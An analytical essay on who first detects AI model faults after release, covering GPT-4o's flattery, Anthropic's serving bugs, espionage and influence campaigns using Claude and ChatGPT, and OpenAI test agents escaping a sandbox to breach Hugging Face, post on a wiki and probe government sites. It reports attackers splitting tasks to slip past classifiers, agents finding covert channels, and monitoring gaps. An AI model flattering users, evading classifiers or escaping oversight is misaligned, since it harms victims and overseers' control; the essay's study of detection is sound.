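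After the release, OpenAI's staff watched early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its system prompt that night, three days after the release began. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that a new prompt alone could not have solved the problem, because training had built the flattery into the model.

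OpenAI did not say whether its staff or its users noticed the flattery first. Users probably supplied much of the evidence, since their feedback was one of the signals OpenAI was watching and the rollback followed widespread complaints. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so users had not been told to look for anything. The company has since promised to test for flattery before release and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

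### Three bugs behind worse answers

In August 2025 some of Anthropic's customers began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.
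- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- A change made at about the same time affected how Claude picks each next word. It exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips, and Claude sometimes dropped the likeliest word. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after users of the second had reported matching problems.

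The models had not changed, so these were later failures if we count from the models' release, but missed failures if we count from the release of each software change, because Anthropic's usual checks had not caught them.

Staff had seen a symptom related to the third bug in December 2024, when Claude occasionally dropped the most likely word. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug.

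Anthropic said its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the tests were noisy. An invented example shows how much noise matters. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60 per cent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 per cent of the questions go to the wrong servers, its average score falls by

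0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, eight times the fall. Anthropic would need about 250,000 questions to make the fall twice the size of the chance variation. At 16 per cent, the fall would be 3.2 points. The 1,000-question test would probably show that, but only if its questions went through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will test its live systems continuously.

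The failure was in one way easier to notice in use than in testing. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so affected users often got several poor answers in a row. Most others saw nothing wrong, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers. Privacy rules slowed them further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't see the answers people were complaining about.

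### Misuse that investigators found

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

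The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, so a classifier that judged each request separately would have had little to flag. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

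A dedicated Threat Intelligence team then spent ten days working out the scale of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so the time it took to detect is unknown, but some of the intrusions succeeded before then. The company had already found someone using Claude in break-ins that June, with people directing more of the work. After this campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started building tools to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

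It's hard to say how much of this was a fault in the model. Claude's willingness to believe the cover story was a weakness that presumably existed at release. So did its skill at finding holes in a network, but Anthropic wants network defenders to have that skill.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's investigators reported two influence operations. The Russian one ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators also posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities that featured a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A member of the European Parliament responded to a Polish news report about one of these events, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and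 Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

These operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut had helped get them caught. OpenAI could see those reports, which the schools and the employees could not have seen. But OpenAI had to read them sceptically, because the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

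The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets. The earliest article OpenAI identified dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI announced the bans about 15 months after the first known article. The delay in detection could be shorter, since the group may not have used ChatGPT from the start and OpenAI may have banned some accounts earlier.

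Others also had a chance to catch the Iranian group. Middle East Monitor, a British website, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. One of them claimed to be an American freelance writer, but X's information about the account showed that it connected through an app for West Asia. However, editors could not see that the same person was using ChatGPT to polish articles under several names.

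OpenAI shared what it found with the authorities, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. OpenAI also uses tips from others. Its *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes an investigation that began when staff read a report by Meta, the owner of Facebook, on suspicious activity.

### Agents that escaped during testing

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. The episode is relevant here because its dates show who noticed what, although it happened during a test rather than in customers' use of a product.

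OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. In late May, an internal team saw that models had reached the internet, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiled the dates below from OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

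| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first get indirect access to the internet, through a server that stores software packages |
| 4 July | Their activity makes the server fail, and OpenAI cancels stolen credentials and repairs a flaw |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to send one another messages |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an attack by AI agents |
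| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realises that its models were the attackers |

OpenAI did not make a substantial repair until 39 days after the agents first had internet access, when a server failure prompted it. The repair was too narrow, and four days later the agents had another means of communicating.

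Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack publicly before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Early coverage gave OpenAI more credit: The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* said the two companies' security teams had detected and stopped the breach simultaneously. Within weeks, a fuller account changed the answer to who found it first, so an early company statement is weak evidence on that point.

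In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. If so, it was monitoring its customers' agents more closely than its own most capable ones. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that would block the models, since they would have distorted the test, but a monitor that only alerted staff need not have distorted it. The company plans to monitor its research models' written reasoning and to centralise its response to incidents.

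Outside researchers found further cases. In September 2026 a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-inactive website for German software developers. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

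Soon afterwards Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that an agent apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Meanwhile, OpenAI's own review had found agents using other government sites in unexpected ways, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. OpenAI said none of the incidents was a breach, but Transluce's head of governance described "an array of gray-area tactics", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*.

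When outsiders assess a company's system, they and the company often disagree about what counts as a failure, and they have to agree on that before anyone can ask who found a failure first. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that it was fair by another measure, because a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

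### The cases side by side

| Case | Fault present at release? | Noticed beforehand? | Who saw it first afterwards | Time until action | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Testers felt that something was off | Probably users, along with OpenAI's staff | 3 days | Tests for flattery before release |
| Claude's misrouted requests | No, a later change caused it | No | Users | 30 days | Continuous tests on live systems |
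| Claude's stray characters | No, a later change caused it | No | Probably users | 8 days | Tests for odd characters |
| Claude's dropped words | No, a later change exposed a hidden bug | A related symptom, 8 months earlier | Unclear for one model, users for another | 10 to 18 days | A more exact way to choose words |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Partly | Anthropic knew of similar misuse | Anthropic's investigators | Unknown | Better cyber classifiers |
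| Russian front organisation | Hard to say | Unknown | OpenAI's investigators | Unknown | Bans on the accounts |
| Iranian articles | Hard to say | Unknown | OpenAI's investigators | About 15 months after the first known article | Bans on the accounts |
| Hugging Face breach | Models under test | Staff saw early signs | Hugging Face | 39 days from first internet access | More monitoring of research models |
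| DSEwiki posts | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear, but outsiders published first | Unknown | Rules for disclosing such incidents |
| Education Department website | Unclear | Unknown | Transluce | Unknown | OpenAI began reviewing Transluce's findings |

"Hard to say" appears twice because ChatGPT is meant to write fluent articles and reports. Any fault lay in the safeguards that let these groups keep their accounts, and no one could have tested those safeguards against a group that had not yet signed up.

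### Whether users notice a model's faults first

The developers' investigators did better than anyone else at finding misuse. They also had evidence that nobody else had, because the attackers and propagandists had to type their plans into the product. Most victims saw only an intrusion or a plausible article, and the users responsible were not going to report themselves.

When the fault was in the model's answers, users generally seem to have noticed first. They clearly did with Claude's misrouted requests, and probably did with GPT-4o. Anthropic and OpenAI both had staff and tests to catch faults, but a user who relies on Claude for work every day knows what a normal answer looks like, and millions of users try far more tasks than any test covers.

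OpenAI provides a counterexample. It uses its model GPT-5.4 to check tens of millions of records of its staff's work with coding agents. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor flags bad behaviour within 30 minutes. It found every incident that employees had reported, as well as others they would have missed. The monitor did better than these employees, even though they were users themselves and presumably more alert than most.

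The difference probably lies in what each can see. An agent that gets around a restriction while writing a program may still deliver a working program, so its user has no reason to complain, but its log records what it did. A slightly worse answer leaves no such record. Automatic measures can miss even a large decline in quality. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of what it had been.

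Users also don't help find failures that harm somebody else. ChatGPT users had no reason to visit DSEwiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so researchers had to search for the posts.

Users liked the GPT-4o update in the A/B test, so its flattery could easily have been another fault they let pass. They may have objected later because a flattering answer is pleasant when rated alone, and becomes irritating or alarming only after a dozen more, or when people compare their experiences in public. Users caught this fault because it was blatant, which gives little reason to expect that they would catch subtler ones.

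A developer can sometimes learn from users who don't complain. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to read conversations for signs that the model failed to help, including cases where users did not realise that anything was wrong. Repeatedly rephrasing the same request may be one such sign. This method could combine users' evidence with the company's much faster than waiting for complaints to pile up, as happened at Anthropic. However, it requires permission to analyse the conversations, and it would not have helped with a user who was delighted by the flattery.

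### Which catches become public

Developers mostly choose which of these cases to publish. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) presents "a sample of case studies", and there is no reason to think the sample is random. A report on misuse shows the company's investigators succeeding, and it can serve the company in other ways too. For example, one of the Chinese networks in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had links to accounts that were spreading false claims about OpenAI.

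Accounts of a model's own faults are more embarrassing, and companies seem to publish the fullest ones when the public already knows that something went wrong. Users had complained loudly about GPT-4o before OpenAI explained what had happened. Anthropic said it does not usually share so much detail about its systems, and used its postmortem to deny that it ever lowers Claude's quality when demand is high. OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach in detail after Hugging Face had announced it. All three accounts give exact dates, whereas the published descriptions of the misuse campaigns omit when the investigators first became suspicious.

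The public may never learn of a fault that a monitoring team finds and fixes before anyone complains, and won't learn of one that nobody finds. The figures below are invented to show how misleading the published cases could be.

| Who finds the fault first | Faults in a year | Cases the company publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring team | 40 | 2 |
| Users | 20 | 10 |
| Nobody | 40 | 0 |

The monitoring team found two-thirds of the faults that came to light, but anyone reading only the 12 published cases would conclude that users find five in six faults before the team does. When the 40 undetected faults are included, the team caught 40 per cent of the total, so a reader who knew about its unpublished catches but not the undetected faults would overrate the team. The actual figures could be better or worse, and outsiders cannot tell which.

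One company's disclosure can also prompt others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. The sudden run of reports in the summer of 2026 may therefore reflect companies' willingness to disclose failures as much as how often their agents misbehaved.

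Outside reviews are limited by the scope they are given. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and they produced 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period suited a study of how the agents carried out the attack, but it excluded the weeks in May and June when staff had seen the warning signs and the test continued.

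After the DSEwiki report, OpenAI said it was "past time" for standards on sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The company has since introduced a disclosure framework and published six reports of worrying behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and recommends what an incident report should contain and which records companies should keep for investigators, including the reasoning agents write down as they work. A fixed rule about what to publish would do most to reduce the selection problem. If companies had to report every fault above a certain severity, with the dates when it began, when staff first saw a sign of it and when they acted, they would get credit for faults they caught without publicity, and slow responses would be harder to hide.

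These cases don't yet show what share of faults monitoring teams catch, or whether one company's team is better than another's. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers at least 37 labelled groups or campaigns, which could mean that Claude attracts more criminals than rival models or that Anthropic has better investigators.

The published delays are not typical either, because they mostly exclude faults that a team fixed within an hour and faults that have gone unnoticed for two years.

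Claims about what can happen are safer, because one well-documented case is enough to support them. For example, a model can pass its tests and still annoy the public within three days, and staff can see a dangerous sign and let the work continue for weeks. These details are unlikely to be invented, because they embarrass the companies that published them. The contrast between misuse and bad answers should also hold, since it depends largely on who can see the evidence rather than on how many cases each side found.

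These cases give little evidence on whether monitors need to be separate from the original assessors. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team works within Safeguards, the organisation that also tests models before release. OpenAI did not say whether the people who monitored GPT-4o during its first weekend had also approved its launch. Dedicated investigators clearly help to find misuse, but that may be because they have the time, skills and logs, rather than because someone else made the original assessment.
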